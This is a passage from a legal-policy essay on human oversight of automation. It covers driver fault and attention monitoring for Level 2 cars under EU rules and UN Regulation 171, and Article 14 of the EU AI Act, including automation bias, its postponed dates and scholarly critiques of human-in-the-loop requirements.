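The rule works less well for silent failures, because there is no request from which to count the ten seconds. In the motorway example, nothing told the driver to act. If a driver can be at fault only ten seconds after a request, she is never at fault, and the manufacturer pays. That is the right result for a driver who was watching, but it seems too generous to McGee, who had a clear view for 11 seconds while he was groping on the floor. A legislature could deal with this by making misuse a separate ground of fault. A driver who picks up a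 phone would then be responsible for that choice, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for the driving.

### The driver monitoring that Europe requires

European rules also try to make the Level 2 driver's duty easier to fulfil by requiring the car to monitor her attention. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU, with or without automation, has needed a system that warns a distracted driver. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn her when she has looked away, typically down towards her lap or a screen, for about 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, it may wait six seconds.

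UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, adds requirements for Level 2 systems. At first, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-off driving on motorways, where the car must instead monitor the driver's eyes or head. If she keeps looking away, the car must tell her within five seconds to look back at the road, and then make the warning more insistent. If she still does not respond, it must stop. After prolonged or repeated inattention, the system must stay disabled until she switches the car off and on.

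Such a lockout would have been a little stricter than the one McGee defeated by shifting into park and back, but a determined driver could still get around it at the roadside. Suspensions lasting days, like those Tesla introduced later, would be harder to evade.

A timer for single glances also misses a series of short ones, as the San Antonio crash showed. None of that driver's last glances at the console was longer than 1.6 seconds, so a limit of 3.5 seconds would not have caught them. These rules also cannot detect a driver who daydreams while facing the road. Drivers can keep looking at the road, as the rules require, but a maker that complies with them has not shown that a driver will catch the car's errors.

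### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Outside vehicles, lawmakers have mostly chosen to put a person in charge of watching. The main example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to decide who receives public benefits. (Cars fall almost entirely under vehicle law instead.)

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anybody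 acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends, which it calls automation bias. This is the weakest of the requirements because, as Kosovicheva's experiment with forewarned drivers suggests, being aware of a bias does little to protect against it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act concentrates on what providers must do to make overseers aware, and pays too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance.

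None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether overseers can do this job depends heavily on how much time they have. A benefits officer who has to approve 100 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. If checking a case properly takes 20 minutes, she can check 21 and will pass the other 79 more or less on trust. Unlike a driver, she faces no physical deadline, so her employer could give her enough time by assigning fewer cases. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum caseload, but it does require oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably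 read that as requiring a workload at which people catch errors.

Legal scholars doubt that many organisations will go that far. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can even do harm, because a named overseer makes a flawed system look safe to adopt and lets its vendor and the agency shift responsibility for its mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish the purposes a person may serve in such a system, which include correcting errors and being someone others can hold accountable. An overseer who is there only to be held accountable is what Elish calls a moral crumple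 zone.

This criticism is justified for a rule that requires only a human signature. Article 14 is better because it places its duties on providers and employers and does not itself make the overseer liable for what she misses. Her employer can still discipline her, and the people harmed may still blame her. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the system suits the decision and that experiments support the kind of oversight it proposes. If tests showed that officers with four minutes per case missed most of the errors, the agency would have to give them more time, improve the system or do without it.
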